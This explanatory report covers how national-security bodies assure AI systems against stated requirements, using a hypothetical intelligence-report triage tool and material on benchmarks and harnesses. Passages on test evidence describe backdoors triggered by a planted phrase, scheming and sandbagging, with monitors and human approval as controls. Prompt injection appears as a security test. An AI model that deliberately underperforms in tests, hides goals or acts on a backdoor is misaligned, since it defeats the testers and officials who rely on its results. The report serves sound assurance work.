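# Assurance of AI in National Security: Assessing a System Against Stated Requirements

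## What is AI assurance in national security, and who takes part in it?

AI assurance is the work of finding out how far people can rely on an AI system for its intended use, and reporting this to whoever decides whether to use it. In national security, these decision-makers work in armed forces, defence ministries and intelligence agencies. Outside companies often supply all or part of the system, but the decision-makers must still judge it against their own requirements. A requirement is a statement, fixed before testing, of what the system must or must not do, under which conditions and how reliably.

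Document triage is an everyday example. Suppose an intelligence agency holds half a million files from seized laptops but has only enough analysts to read a few thousand. It buys software that ranks the files so that analysts open the most promising ones first. On most days no one's life depends on how a single file is ranked, but no one will ever read a file ranked 400,000th.

### The model, the agent and the deployed system

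The word "system" can mean three things. The *model* is the trained AI component alone, which takes in the text of a file and returns a summary or a relevance score. An *agent* is a model with software around it, mainly tools it can call, a memory, and a control loop that feeds the result of each step into the next. A triage agent might read a file, look up a name from it in another database, and keep the answer for next week's batch. The *deployed system* is what the agency runs: the model or agent, the data that flows into it, the analysts' screen, the analysts themselves, and office rules such as how many low-ranked files somebody must check by hand.

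In *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026) treat these as nested levels and doubt that evidence from an inner level holds at an outer one. Testers can describe statistically how much a model's answers vary from run to run, but in an agent each output becomes the next input, so the same variation has different effects as it passes from step to step. An agent that keeps memories also changes from week to week, even if nobody has declared a change. Some behaviour appears only when people and software work together. For example, a test of the model will not reveal whether the analysts have fallen into the habit of never scrolling past the first hundred files.

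Safeguards are often outside the model, for instance in the user interface, according to Powell and Oswald's *Assurance of Third-Party AI Systems for UK National Security* (2024), a study for the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI. A system can therefore be acceptable despite a weak model, or bad despite a strong one.

### Testing, evaluation and the decision to field

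Richard and colleagues distinguish testing, evaluation and the fielding decision, which are easily confused. Testing generates data about a system's behaviour under stated conditions, for example by running 2,000 files of known relevance through the triage software and recording the priority it gives each one. Evaluation judges that data against stated criteria, such as whether the software gave low priority to few enough of the relevant files and whether the test files resemble those on the laptops. An authority that is usually outside the test organisation then makes the fielding decision, weighing that judgement together with operational need, cost and schedule. An agency might reasonably field a triage tool with mediocre results because the alternative is to leave the files unread, or turn down a good one because it costs too much.

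These terms have different meanings even within one government. The Ministry of Defence's *Test and Evaluation (T&E)*, guidance last updated in January 2026, treats testing and evaluation as one "disciplined collection and analysis of evidence". *Evaluation-driven approach to building safe, fair and reliable AI*, a framework for British public bodies, uses "testing" for checks on the whole system and "evaluation" for checks on the model inside it, but also says that testing generates the evidence and evaluation interprets it. A buyer who receives an "evaluation report" should first find out which meaning the writer intended.

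Verification checks a system against its written specification, while validation checks it against the user's need. *Assurance of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Systems*, a 2021 guide from Dstl, the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory, describes verification as asking whether we built the thing right and validation as asking whether we built the right thing. Suppose the specification requires 95% of the relevant files to appear in the top tenth of the list, and they do. The system passes verification. But if the list contains half a million files, the top tenth is 50,000, and the analysts can read only a few thousand. The system therefore fails validation, and the fault lies with whoever wrote the specification.

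The US Department of the Air Force (DAF) long tested systems in two separate phases, as the National Academies' *Test and Evaluation of DAF AI-Enabled Systems* (2023) describes. Developmental testing checks that a system meets its technical specifications and complies with the contract. Operational testing checks whether representative personnel can accomplish a mission with the system in its planned environment. Systems that failed either phase went back to the engineers, and those that passed both were cleared for fielding. The report says this separation served most weapon systems well for some 70 years but fails for AI. Models need retraining as conditions in the field change, so testers never receive a finished system to pass from one phase to the next.

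Several kinds of organisation take part in assurance. The supplier is any outside body that designs, trains, adapts or runs part of the system, and may be a start-up, a multinational, a university or another agency. It usually tests its own product first and knows the most about how it was made. A test organisation then produces evidence that does not depend on the supplier's claims. In the US Air Force, the Air Force Test Center does much of this work. The UK Ministry of Defence's guidance names Dstl, the procurement arm Defence Equipment & Support, the front line commands and the company QinetiQ, which provides test ranges under a long-term agreement. Private firms also sell assurance. The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) counts more than 524 companies in the British market, across the whole economy, and acknowledges that the quality of what they sell is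 unclear.

The buying body, the government organisation that acquires and will use the system, knows the job better than any supplier can. Powell and Oswald expect it to run its own performance tests in most cases, because a supplier cannot fully reproduce the setting of use. The last participant is the responsible official, who decides whether to field the system and accepts the residual risk, meaning the risk that remains after testing and safeguards. The *Evaluation-driven approach* leaves the "go/no-go" choice to senior responsible owners and governance boards. The Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), an internal directive, provides for Responsible AI Senior Officers, whom defence organisations consult about putting the directive into practice.

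A law enforcement lawyer suggested to Powell and Oswald that a multidisciplinary board should brief the responsible officer on technical, legal and ethical questions. The idea is sensible, but Powell and Oswald acknowledge two weaknesses. People with the right range of expertise are scarce, and approvers may be reluctant to take final accountability for a system that none of them can fully understand.

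### What assurance covers

Powell and Oswald define AI assurance as the processes needed to evaluate and communicate, repeatedly over a system's life, the extent to which the system meets three conditions:

- It does everything it is said to do, and nothing it should not do.
- It complies with the values of the organisation deploying it and upholds established ethical principles.
- It complies with the law and suits the specific context of use.

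The shorter wording in their executive summary omits the law. This is a large omission for an intelligence agency, because statutes and warrants limit what data it may acquire and how it may analyse them.

For the triage tool, the first condition covers both ranking the files properly and not sending their contents to the supplier's servers. The second covers questions such as whether the agency accepts software treating a person's name or language as a sign of relevance. The third requires someone to check that the agency's legal authority over the laptops extends to this kind of analysis. It also limits the verdict to one use, so if the agency later wants to screen job applicants with the same software, it has to assemble evidence for that use.

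The definition is based on 28 interviews with people in government, industry and academia, and a workshop with 11 industry representatives, all held between June and September 2023. Interviewees also said that assurance does not eliminate risk, set rigid rules for developers, or rank systems numerically. Powell and Oswald present this as a consensus, though they cite a single interview for each point. They also report that interviewees differed in emphasis, with some caring most about security and performance and others about law and ethics.

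The point about risk agrees with older engineering usage. Dstl's guide says that assurance does not guarantee trustworthiness or complete safety. It tells assessors to look for evidence against the system, and says that an assessor who finds none has probably not looked hard enough. The University of York's glossary for work on autonomous systems defines assurance as "justified confidence in a property", so the term applies to particular properties. Even so, one government interviewee told Powell and Oswald that decision-makers had turned away from the word because it creates false confidence when nobody states the residual risk.

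Ranking is useful earlier in the process, for producing a shortlist. The UK government says the Ministry of Defence's AI Model Arena, a platform for comparing suppliers' products, can assess up to 100 models at once. The government places this comparison before the fuller testing that precedes deployment. Assurance begins in earnest with the candidate the buying body intends to use, assessed for its intended job.

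### What sets the security setting apart

Any organisation that buys AI needs some assurance, but security bodies need more because, according to Powell and Oswald, they have a low tolerance for error and their systems must meet higher standards of robustness, security and compliance. The National Academies committee gives the example of a model mislabelling an object in an image, which is trivial unless the label informs a targeting decision. The stakes vary a good deal within national security, however. Dstl bases the amount of assurance on the likelihood and consequence of failure, and on exposure, which is how many copies of a system run and for how long. Most of a triage tool's errors do little harm, for example, but its exposure is high because it has half a million chances to make one.

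Security bodies also face opponents who want their systems to fail. Dstl's guide describes a backdoor attack, in which an adversary alters a small part of the training data so that the model misbehaves only in very specific circumstances, which makes the fault hard to spot. The triage tool can be misled more simply, since the people under investigation wrote the files and may have written some of them to deceive. Opponents also hinder testing. The Ministry of Defence says that satellite surveillance now persistently undermines the security of real-world trials, and that testers cannot usefully represent advanced adversary systems in live tests. Buyers cannot assume that suppliers have addressed these threats. A government expert told Powell and Oswald that he would expect most companies to be good at other kinds of testing but to miss security.

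Secrecy makes all of this harder. The agency may be unable to show its supplier the seized files, in which case the supplier has to test on other data. Interviewees therefore stressed the value of having security-cleared staff at the supplier. Outside groups can discuss hypothetical scenarios but not the operation itself, so fewer people can notice a mistake. Limited connectivity can also be a problem. The National Academies committee points out that many commercial products for monitoring and retraining models are designed for a constant, fast connection to the system in use, which forward-deployed units will often lack.

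Government also depends on commercial suppliers, which are sometimes the only source of the most advanced systems because government is short of skills and the private sector moves fast. Suppliers hold the information that an assessor needs and have commercial reasons not to share it. One government interviewee called the origin of training data the "biggest issue" with third-party AI. Buyers are also moving faster than before. *Redesigning UK Defense Procurement for the AI Era* (2026), from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that the Ministry of Defence has used a three-month fast track for software, AI and off-the-shelf products since April 2026. Contracts worth more than £20 million had previously taken an average of 6.5 years to award. Three months leaves little time to gather evidence about a supplier's model.

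### From safety engineering to AI

The idea of assurance comes from industries where failures can kill people. Engineers in those industries set out claims about a system, the evidence for them, and the argument connecting the two in a single document called an assurance case. They later extended the method to software, then to AI, and most recently to the ethics of AI. Powell and Oswald's template for documenting a supplier's system derives from this method.

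Accidents shaped the institutions as well as the method. The US Air Force set up its test centre in 1951 partly to reduce an unacceptable rate of aircraft mishaps. British defence built its system of "duty holders", named individuals who answer for risks to life, after the 2009 Haddon-Cave report on the loss of a Nimrod aircraft. Spayne (2024), of the Royal Navy and Cranfield University, has examined whether that system suits AI. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues, 2021), written for Dstl, adapts the safety case, the best-known form of assurance case, to systems with machine-learning components.

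One part of the older method does not transfer well to machine learning. For a conventional system, engineers break a broad intention down into precise low-level requirements, test each one, and reason back up to the behaviour of the whole. Dstl explains that with machine learning, the requirements are expressed partly through the training data, and the step from intention to detail is much less precise. Assessors can still collect individual pieces of evidence, but they cannot combine them in the same way to draw conclusions about the whole system. The Military Aviation Authority (2025), which regulates British military flying, also finds that the main difference from ordinary software lies in low-level requirements and their verification. It warns that the resulting safety risks may be difficult to quantify, and says that it cannot yet prescribe a way of resolving them without "architectural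 mitigation", which in engineering generally means designing the rest of the system to contain the faults of one part.

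## What does it mean for an AI system to meet a stated requirement?

A system meets a requirement when it does a specified task often enough under specified conditions, and testers have enough evidence to show that it does. Most of the difficulty lies in writing the requirement. Officials usually begin with a need, such as "help analysts find the reports that matter". No test can show whether a tool meets that need until someone specifies which reports matter, how many the tool may miss, and how many useless ones analysts will accept.

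### From a need to a testable statement

In a hypothetical example with invented numbers, an intelligence agency receives 100,000 reports a day, of which about 100 matter. Its ten analysts can each read 200 reports in a shift, or 2,000 a day between them. The agency wants a tool that reads every report and forwards those that deserve an analyst's time. Its officials require the tool to forward at least 95% of the reports that matter and no more than 2,000 reports a day in total.

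Neither limit is useful alone. A tool could catch all 100 relevant reports by forwarding everything, or stay within the 2,000 limit by forwarding nothing. Choosing 2,000 reports at random would catch about two of the 100. A tool that only just satisfies both limits forwards 95 relevant reports and 1,905 irrelevant ones. Analysts still discard about 20 reports for every one they keep, but they read only a fiftieth of the original number.

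The *function* here is forwarding reports. Summarising them is not part of the function, and neither is using AI. The US Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) treats the use of AI as a design choice that should not itself be a requirement. If a list of keywords could satisfy both limits, the agency should be willing to buy one.

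The *measure* is the share of relevant reports that the tool forwards, which engineers call recall, together with the total number of reports it forwards each day. Plain accuracy would be a bad measure because a tool that forwarded nothing would be right about 99.9% of the reports.

Of the two *thresholds*, the cap of 2,000 comes from the analysts' reading capacity, while the 95% is a policy decision to accept that about five relevant reports will go unread every day. The 95% also needs a stated period over which it is measured. Suppose the tool has a 95% chance of catching each relevant report, independently of the others. On about 38% of days, it will catch fewer than 95 out of 100 by chance. If officials want it to catch at least 95 on nineteen days out of twenty, they need a tool with about a 97.4% chance of catching each one. They might sensibly apply the 95% to each month and the cap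 to each day, since the analysts have no spare hours for clearing a backlog.

*Operating conditions* are the languages, formats, sources and volumes for which the limits hold. For an aircraft, they might be a range of altitudes, speeds and weather, and the Department of Defense points out that behaviour inside those limits generally changes smoothly. In many machine-learning models, a small change in the input can produce a large change in the output, so pockets of bad performance may lie anywhere inside the declared range. Writing the conditions down is still necessary, but good results at two points do not show that the system performs well between them.

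The threshold is the performance the tool must reach, and the *level of confidence* is how sure the tester must be, from the evidence, that the tool reaches it. The two are easy to confuse, especially when both are 95%. A tester who has seen the tool catch 19 of 20 relevant reports has observed a rate of 95%, but so few reports are weak evidence of the tool's true rate. A later section covers how many are enough.

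The *consequence of failure* governs the other choices. If a missed report usually means a late entry in a database, 95% may be generous. If it could mean an attack that nobody saw coming, officials will want a higher threshold, more confidence, or a second way of catching the same report. The agency's requirement might end up like this:

> In each calendar month, the tool must forward at least 95% of the incoming reports that the agency's review panel would mark as relevant to its current priorities. It must forward no more than 2,000 reports on any day. Both limits apply to text reports in English, Arabic and Russian, at volumes of up to 120,000 a day. Before the tool enters service, testers must show with 95% confidence that it meets the first limit. If the tool misses a relevant report, probably no one will ever read it.

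A requirement this precise can still be impractical to test. If only one report in a thousand is relevant, the panel would have to read about 100,000 reports to find 100 relevant ones. The Department of Defense therefore wants its testers to check, while requirements are still being drafted, that each one has a feasible and affordable test programme.

### Which requirements can have a number

The triage tool will have to satisfy other requirements besides this one. The examples in the table are invented too.

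| Kind | Example for the triage tool | What a number can settle | What needs judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performance | Forward at least 95% of relevant reports | The share forwarded | Whether a given report is relevant |
| Security | Text planted in one report must not change how the tool treats others | How many of 1,000 planted attacks succeed | Whether a capable opponent would attack in these ways |
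| Law and ethics | Open only reports that the agency's warrants cover, and intrude no more than necessary | How many reports outside the warrants the tool opens | Whether the intrusion is proportionate |
| Human-machine team | Analysts using the tool must pick out at least 90 of every 100 relevant reports | How many they pick out | Whether they rely on the tool for good reasons |

Every row has something in its last column, including the performance row. A number always depends on somebody's earlier judgement about what to count.

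Measurements can inform legal judgements about a system. Powell and Oswald treat compliance with warrants and authorisations as a source of the properties a system must have. They also suggest that assurance can give lawyers the facts about datasets and outputs they need to decide how intrusive an analysis is. For example, a tester can count how many people's messages a tool opens, but can't measure whether that number is proportionate under human rights law.

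Ethical principles are even harder to test. The Department of Defense requires its AI to be responsible, traceable, reliable and governable, but acknowledges that good metrics for these principles do not yet exist. Its policy on autonomous weapons requires designs that let commanders exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and the Department wants testers to be given this requirement as a testable hypothesis. Testers can time how long an operator takes to stop an engagement, but they cannot measure whether the level of human judgment is "appropriate". The requirement should therefore state who will decide that and on what evidence.

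Requirements for the human-machine team are often omitted because the tool's own results look sufficient. Suppose the tool forwards 95 of the 100 relevant reports, and analysts with under two and a half minutes for each report recognise nine-tenths of them. The agency ends up with about 85, so the team fails the requirement in the table even though the tool meets its own. The National Academies' *Test and Evaluation Challenges in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems* (2023) identifies this as a persistent problem for testers, who must know what to test a model against both on its own and as part of a larger system. Measures of an individual operator's trust and workload are well established, but the Department of Defense describes measures of how people and machines work together as incomplete.

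### Prohibitions

One Department of Defense checklist for testers covers whether operators can understand and trust a system. Its questions include whether the system, when people use it correctly, will "dependably do well what it is designed to do" and "dependably not do undesirable things", and whether the people working with it will dependably use it correctly.

The first two questions lead to different kinds of requirement. The triage tool is designed to do one thing, which can be described in a page. But nobody can list every undesirable thing it might do, so the agency has to choose particular acts to forbid: the tool must not send report contents outside the agency's network, alter or delete a report, or follow instructions in a report's text.

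A prohibition also needs details that a performance requirement does not, such as whether it applies to the model or to the deployed system. If the tool tries to contact an outside server and a firewall blocks it, the attempt breaches a prohibition on the model but not one on the deployed system. The agency should decide beforehand which it means, and it probably wants to hear about the attempt in either case.

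For a prohibition, a system's worst-case performance matters, and its average performance is of little use. The Department of Defense expects testers of machine-learning systems to examine the two separately, often by different methods, because a standard test plan can miss failures that lie between its test points. The declared conditions for a prohibition should include people who are trying to cause the worst case.

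Sometimes the agency can enforce a prohibition without trusting the model, as it does with the firewall. A more elaborate method, runtime assurance, uses a monitor that tracks the model during operation and switches to a simpler, more dependable component when the model appears untrustworthy. According to the Department of Defense, testers must then check that the monitor detects problems, that the switch happens in time, and that the fallback performs well enough.

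### Showing a breach and showing compliance

Pistillo and Stix argue in *Assurance of Frontier AI Built for National Security* (2025) that tests can show that a model is unreliable but cannot certify that it is reliable. They write for Apollo Research, which evaluates models for the kind of behaviour they warn about, and address the American bodies drafting new guidance on AI assurance.

One paper defines reliability by the Department of Defense's first two questions, which it interprets as being about propensity, meaning whether a model tends to behave as its developers and users intend. Tests can catch a model behaving otherwise, but according to the paper, no known test can guarantee that it has the right propensity. The paper therefore proposes something like a background check, in which testers look for facts that count against the model.

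Pistillo and Stix worry most about scheming, in which a model pursues goals that its developers or users did not intend while hiding those goals or its abilities. One form is sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms in a test. If a model is scheming, a clean test result may mean only that the testers missed something. Pistillo and Stix therefore also want controls around the model, such as human approval for consequential actions, and separate tests of whether those controls work.

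This is a good argument about whether a system "behaves as intended", because that claim covers every input and situation, and testers see only some of them. It is much weaker against a narrow requirement like the triage tool's 95%. Testers can draw a random sample from a month's reports, have the panel mark them, and count how many of the relevant ones the tool forwarded. If the count is high enough, they have evidence, at the stated level of confidence, that the tool's rate exceeds 95%. This is not a guarantee, but the agency accepted some chance of error when it set a confidence level.

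A breach of this requirement is no easier to show than compliance. The tool is allowed to miss 5% of reports, so one missed report doesn't show a breach, and testers need statistics to reach either verdict. With a prohibition, a breach is easier to show than compliance. A single leaked report shows that the tool has broken a rule against leaking, but even after ten thousand clean runs, the tool might leak a report on the next one.

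The conclusion that the tool meets the 95% requirement depends on three assumptions: the sample resembles the reports that arrive in service, the tool stays the same, and it behaves under test as it does in use. The last assumption would fail if the tool were scheming, or if an opponent had planted a backdoor through the training data. A tool with a backdoor might catch 97% of the relevant reports in any ordinary sample but discard every report that contains a certain phrase. Testers can make a test harder to tell from normal service by running the tool on live reports alongside the existing process, but this won't reveal a backdoor if the opponent has not yet used the phrase that triggers it.

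Pistillo and Stix think agencies should write down acceptable failure rates before testing. Their template clause requires that a team of human attackers, in a set number of hours and tests, find no more than a set number of instances of a forbidden behaviour. This clause is testable, but it limits what the attackers find rather than what the model does, so it is easier to pass with a weaker team. The clause has blanks for the attackers' experience, resources and access to the model, which helps if the agency fills them in with demanding requirements. Pistillo and Stix acknowledge that the science cannot yet support a precise threshold for scheming. For now, they would use these rates to identify what is clearly intolerable, and in some uses, such as warfighting, the acceptable rate could be zero.

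Testing cannot put a bound on a trained model's worst errors. The Department of Defense notes that formal methods, which use mathematical proof, can do so in some cases, though it regards applying them to machine learning as largely a matter for research.

### Requirements that the system meets while the mission fails

The Department of Defense describes a hypothetical device that samples the air and uses machine learning to detect chemical weapons. The specification rewards a high probability of detecting an attack, so training penalises missed attacks heavily. The model learns to raise the alarm at almost anything, and soldiers cannot use the detector. Adding a limit on false alarms helps only if the balance between missed attacks and false alarms matches what commanders would choose. The department calls this kind of mismatch a common failure in machine learning, and warns that developers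 generally cannot work out by themselves which errors a mission can tolerate.

The triage requirement already limits both errors, but a tool can meet it and still miss a whole category of relevant reports. If five of the 100 relevant reports each day are in Russian, a tool that discards everything in Russian can meet the requirement every month. The agency could set a separate threshold for each language, or for the most serious kinds of report, but someone has to anticipate the need for each threshold, and each needs its own evidence.

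The Department of Defense advises caution with comparative wording, such as "detects targets as well as humans", because it could mean the best human or the average one, on a good day or across all days. Human performance also varies a great deal on the sort of task that an agency would give to AI.

A requirement can also be too tight. The National Academies committee worries that defence buyers could reject systems with better than expected results because they miss some narrowly defined figure. A triage tool that catches 99 of the 100 relevant reports but forwards 2,050 might miss such a figure, though most analysts would gladly take it. The committee wants a balance between overly broad and needlessly restrictive specifications, and cites Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that applied computer vision to drone video. Maven had no formal requirements for how well its models should perform.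 Its team devised measures and ran tests, but acceptance depended mainly on agreeing with the operational users that a model did well enough under operational conditions, compared with existing methods that did not use AI.

Maven's approach was quick and kept the users' needs in view. But when the standard for "well enough" is worked out while the results are being discussed, an outsider cannot easily tell whether the models met it or the users lowered it. The committee recognises a related danger, that the contract will stop matching the users' needs, and relies on constant dialogue to prevent it. For the tool that forwards 2,050 reports, a simpler remedy is for the testers to report that it has not met the requirement, and for the responsible official to field it anyway and record why. If officials now think the cap was wrong, they can change it openly for the next test.

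### Assistants without a list of tasks

Some systems have no single function to specify. An agency might give its staff a general assistant built on a large language model, and they will use it to translate, summarise, draft, write code and do things that nobody foresaw. The Department of Defense observes that people often use generative models for purposes very different from those they were trained for. Testers may therefore have to find out which tasks a model can do reliably, as well as how well it does a given task. The department says this kind of testing is in its infancy. Under the department's ethical principles, AI should have "explicit, well-defined uses", but a general assistant has none until somebody specifies them.

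The agency can declare operating conditions by listing five approved tasks, writing a requirement for each, and treating everything else as outside those conditions. This is the cleanest option, provided that something stops staff from using the assistant for other tasks, or at least warns them. The agency can also write requirements that apply to every task, for example that the assistant must send nothing outside the network and that every document it cites must exist. Finally, it can sample how staff use the assistant. A panel might check 500 answers a month against a requirement that no more than 2% contain a serious error. This would measure how well the assistant handled that month's mix of tasks, but people tend to try harder tasks once the easy ones have worked. Even together, these approaches do not show that the assistant is reliable at whatever staff may ask of it. The problem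 is worse for software that chooses its own intermediate goals, as a later section explains.

### Answers that experts dispute

The triage requirement refers to reports that the panel "would mark as relevant", as though its members would all mark the same ones. Suppose two senior analysts review the same day's reports and each mark 100 as relevant, with 90 in common. The tool forwards 88 of those 90, nine of the ten that only the first analyst marked, and three of the ten that only the second marked. It passes against the first analyst's list, having caught 97 of the 100 reports, but fails against the second's, having caught 91. It scores 98% if only the reports that both analysts marked count, and 91% if every report that either marked counts.

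The first analyst would also fail, because she found 90 of the 100 reports on her colleague's list. A tool could still reach 95%. The cap leaves ample room to forward all 110 reports that either analyst marked, and a tool that did so would score 100% against both lists. But the tool in this example passes or fails depending on whose list the testers use.

So the requirement has to include a procedure for deciding what counts as correct, and officials have to set that procedure before anyone sees the tool's output. They might count only the undisputed reports towards the 95% and list the disputed ones separately for human review. They can also test for consistency, which doesn't require an agreed answer. The Department of Defense mentions metamorphic testing, in which testers change an input in a way that should not matter, such as replacing a word with its synonym, and check whether the output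 changes. Consistency is useful, but it doesn't show that the tool is correct, since a tool that discarded every report would also be consistent.

The reason the analysts disagree also matters. If one of them misread some reports, a third reader can settle it. If one counts arms smuggling among the agency's priorities and the other does not, testing cannot resolve the disagreement, and someone senior has to decide whether it is one.

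## Why does a high general score not show that a requirement is met?

General model quality is how well a model performs across many tasks that were not chosen for a particular buyer. It is usually measured by a score on a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, and suppliers advertise these scores prominently. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's launch page for a model it released in September 2026, quotes Greg Kamradt of the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark. He calls Astra "the best model we've ever tested". Astra may well suit an official who needs software to sort intelligence reports, but a high benchmark score does not show that it does, because the benchmark does not test the model against that official's requirements.

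| | General model quality | A stated requirement |
|---|---|---|
| What testers test | A model, in a setup that is the same for every model | The system as the agency will run it |
| The standard | Other models' results, or a human average | A threshold that the buying body fixed beforehand |
| The sample | Tasks that the benchmark's designers chose | Inputs from the declared operating conditions |
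| How errors count | By one scoring rule for all users | By what each kind of error costs this user |
| The result | A score and a rank | A verdict on each requirement |

A benchmark that testers build around one agency's mission falls somewhere between the two, and the next section covers those.

### Two models for the same job

The agency in the previous section needs a triage tool that forwards at least 95% of the 100 or so relevant reports among each day's 100,000, and no more than 2,000 reports in total. Suppose two suppliers each offer a model, and that testers know both models' error rates exactly. (The rates are invented, and how much testing it takes to estimate them is a matter for a later section.)

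The suppliers quote balanced accuracy, the average of the share of relevant reports the model forwards and the share of irrelevant reports it holds back. This is a sensible general measure because a tool that forwards nothing scores only 50%.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant reports forwarded | 99.5% | 96% |
| Irrelevant reports forwarded (false alarms) | 4% | 1.5% |
| Balanced accuracy | 97.75% | 97.25% |
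| Relevant reports forwarded each day | 99.5 | 96 |
| Irrelevant reports forwarded each day | 3,996 | about 1,500 |
| Total forwarded each day | about 4,100 | about 1,600 |
| Verdict | Fails the daily cap | Meets both limits |

Model A has the better score, but it forwards about twice as many reports as the analysts can read. If they read its queue in no particular order, they would get through just under half of it and see about 49 of the 100 relevant reports. With model B, they would read the whole queue and see 96.

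A scores higher than B because balanced accuracy gives a percentage point the same weight for relevant and irrelevant reports. One per cent of the relevant reports is a single report, but one per cent of the irrelevant ones is 999. Forwarding up to 999 irrelevant reports to catch one more relevant one is therefore worthwhile by this measure. A catches 3.5 more relevant reports a day than B and forwards about 2,500 more irrelevant ones, or roughly 700 for each extra catch. That is few enough to raise the score, but each extra catch takes three and a half analysts' shifts, and the agency does not have enough analysts to cover them.

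Another agency might willingly accept that tradeoff. If it had 21 analysts instead of ten, and there was a real chance that a missed report would mean an attack, its officials could set the cap at 4,200 and the threshold at 99%. A would then pass and B would fail, although neither model had changed.

The mix of documents in the test sample also matters. Suppose the suppliers measured their rates on a benchmark with 1,000 relevant and 1,000 irrelevant documents. About 96% of the documents that A forwarded in that test would be relevant. With the same error rates, only 2.4% of the documents it forwards from the agency's daily traffic are relevant. Somebody reading the benchmark results would have no reason to expect so many irrelevant documents.

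Even the ranking depends on which general measure the suppliers choose. B scores higher on plain accuracy, at 98.5% against 96%, and the tool that forwards nothing scores higher than both.

B meets the requirement, but the responsible official should know how narrowly. It clears the 95% threshold by one report a day. The requirement also applies at volumes of up to 120,000 reports, and at that volume B would forward about 1,900, which leaves little room for an unusual day.

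### Changing the cut-off

Model A's supplier could reply that it seems unreasonable to reject the model over a setting that an engineer can change in a minute. Triage models commonly give every report a relevance score, and the software forwards those above a cut-off. If the queue is too long, raising the cut-off will shorten it.

This is a good reply, and A may be the better model. To stay within the cap, A must cut its false alarm rate from 4% to about 1.9%. The number of relevant reports it would lose depends on how much the scores of relevant and irrelevant reports overlap, which can't be worked out from one pair of error rates. If both sets of scores follow bell curves of the same width, A would still catch nearly 99% of the relevant reports and easily beat B. But suppose six of the 100 relevant reports are in a dialect of Arabic that A handles poorly, so all six score only just above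 the old cut-off. The new cut-off would exclude them, and A would then catch 93 or 94 relevant reports and fail the other half of the requirement.

Testers can find out by running A again with the new cut-off, preferably on reports that nobody used in choosing it. If A meets both limits, the agency can buy it. That verdict applies to A with the new cut-off, since A still fails with the old one. A verdict applies to a configuration, meaning one version of a model with particular settings, instructions and surrounding software.

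The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC) is a general measure that does not depend on the cut-off. It is the probability that a model scores a randomly chosen relevant report above a randomly chosen irrelevant one. AUC is useful for comparing models before anyone knows where the cut-off will be, but it covers every false-alarm rate from zero to 100%, and this agency can only use rates below about 1.9%. A model could have a high AUC because it performs well at cut-offs that would send analysts tens of thousands of reports a day, and still perform worse than another model at the cut-offs the agency can use.

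### One model with two scores

Language models have many settings besides a cut-off, and these can change a score substantially. One is the harness, the software that connects a model to a test. ARC-AGI-3 places a model in unfamiliar puzzle games and measures how well it works them out. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the same model scored 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness. The Standard harness lets the model carry forward notes that it chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter harness preserves the model's reasoning between requests, in a form that outsiders cannot read, and condenses long conversations so that the model can build on earlier work. The higher-scoring run also cost less, about $19,000 compared with $26,000.

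The harness affected Astra's score more than reasoning effort did. According to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, Astra scored 96.7% on the Provider Adapter with reasoning effort set to none, 34 points above its result at maximum effort on the Standard harness. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a similar effect with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. In one game, no frontier model on the official leaderboard had got past the first level, but Sol solved all six levels with OpenAI's own harness, which retains reasoning and condenses conversations.

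News coverage then mixed up the two harnesses. Many reports compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, but only Sol's figure came from the Standard harness. TNW admits that its launch story made this mistake. On the Standard harness, Astra scored 62.7%, which is still eight times Sol's score, so the benchmark did detect real progress.

It is more useful for a buyer to ask which harness is closer to the software the agency will run than which of Astra's scores is the true one. If an agency's auditors insist on reading everything the system retains, the agency might have to forbid the hidden reasoning state, and 62.7% would be the better guide. An agency that can use the supplier's full setup might reject a good model if it looked only at that lower figure. The tasks are puzzle games, so even a score from the right harness is little evidence of how well the model would handle intelligence reports.

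### Safety scores without stated rules

Benchmarks for safety and security look more like requirements, because they concern what a system must not do. But their designers often don't state the rule the system must follow. Hong, She and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety*, reviewed 80 benchmarks that test the safety or security of AI agents. They checked whether each benchmark's designers had written down what the agent must or must not do, precisely enough to compare the agent's actions with the text.

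| What the designers wrote down | Benchmarks | Share |
|---|---|---|
| No rules at all | 49 | 61% |
| Only broad goals, with the key terms undefined | 19 | 24% |
| Rules that someone could check | 7 | 9% |
| Too little information to classify | 5 | 6% |

One of the broad goals is "If user requests anything unsafe, do not fulfill", with no explanation of "unsafe". Where there are no rules, the designers expect agents to follow common sense, and the buyer has to infer from the scoring what that means. In the AgentHarm benchmark, for example, an agent is supposed to refuse to forge a passport, although nobody has told it that safety comes before obedience. Most people would agree that it should refuse, but an intelligence service that lawfully makes false papers for its officers might not.

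Benchmark designers also disagree with one another. According to Hong and colleagues, one benchmark's designers expect an agent to ask the user's permission every time before it shares private information, while another's expect it to share such information in "suitable" contexts without asking. The designers of a third, LPS-Bench, count an agent as unsafe if it follows instructions too rigidly and ignores what the user probably meant. But the triage agency wants its tool to follow instructions rigidly when a warrant covers some files and not others.

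Even a single benchmark can be inconsistent. In CRMArenaPro, which tests assistants for sales staff, one task requires the agent to refuse on privacy grounds to say whether a sales lead is qualified, while another requires it to answer a nearly identical question. Hong and colleagues found no single rule that fitted both tasks. An agent with a perfect score on this benchmark would therefore have followed no consistent policy on such questions.

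The researchers used their judgement to classify the benchmarks, because whether a rule is precise enough to check is a matter of degree. Most of the 80 benchmarks also cover general-purpose agents, for which nobody could write a complete list of rules. Missing rules are harder to excuse for agents with one fixed job, such as handling airline bookings, because their tasks and tools are known in advance. Yet 20 of the 25 benchmarks for such agents lack general rules that someone could check. A good score on any of these may still be encouraging, but an agency can't tell from it whether an agent would obey the agency's own prohibitions.

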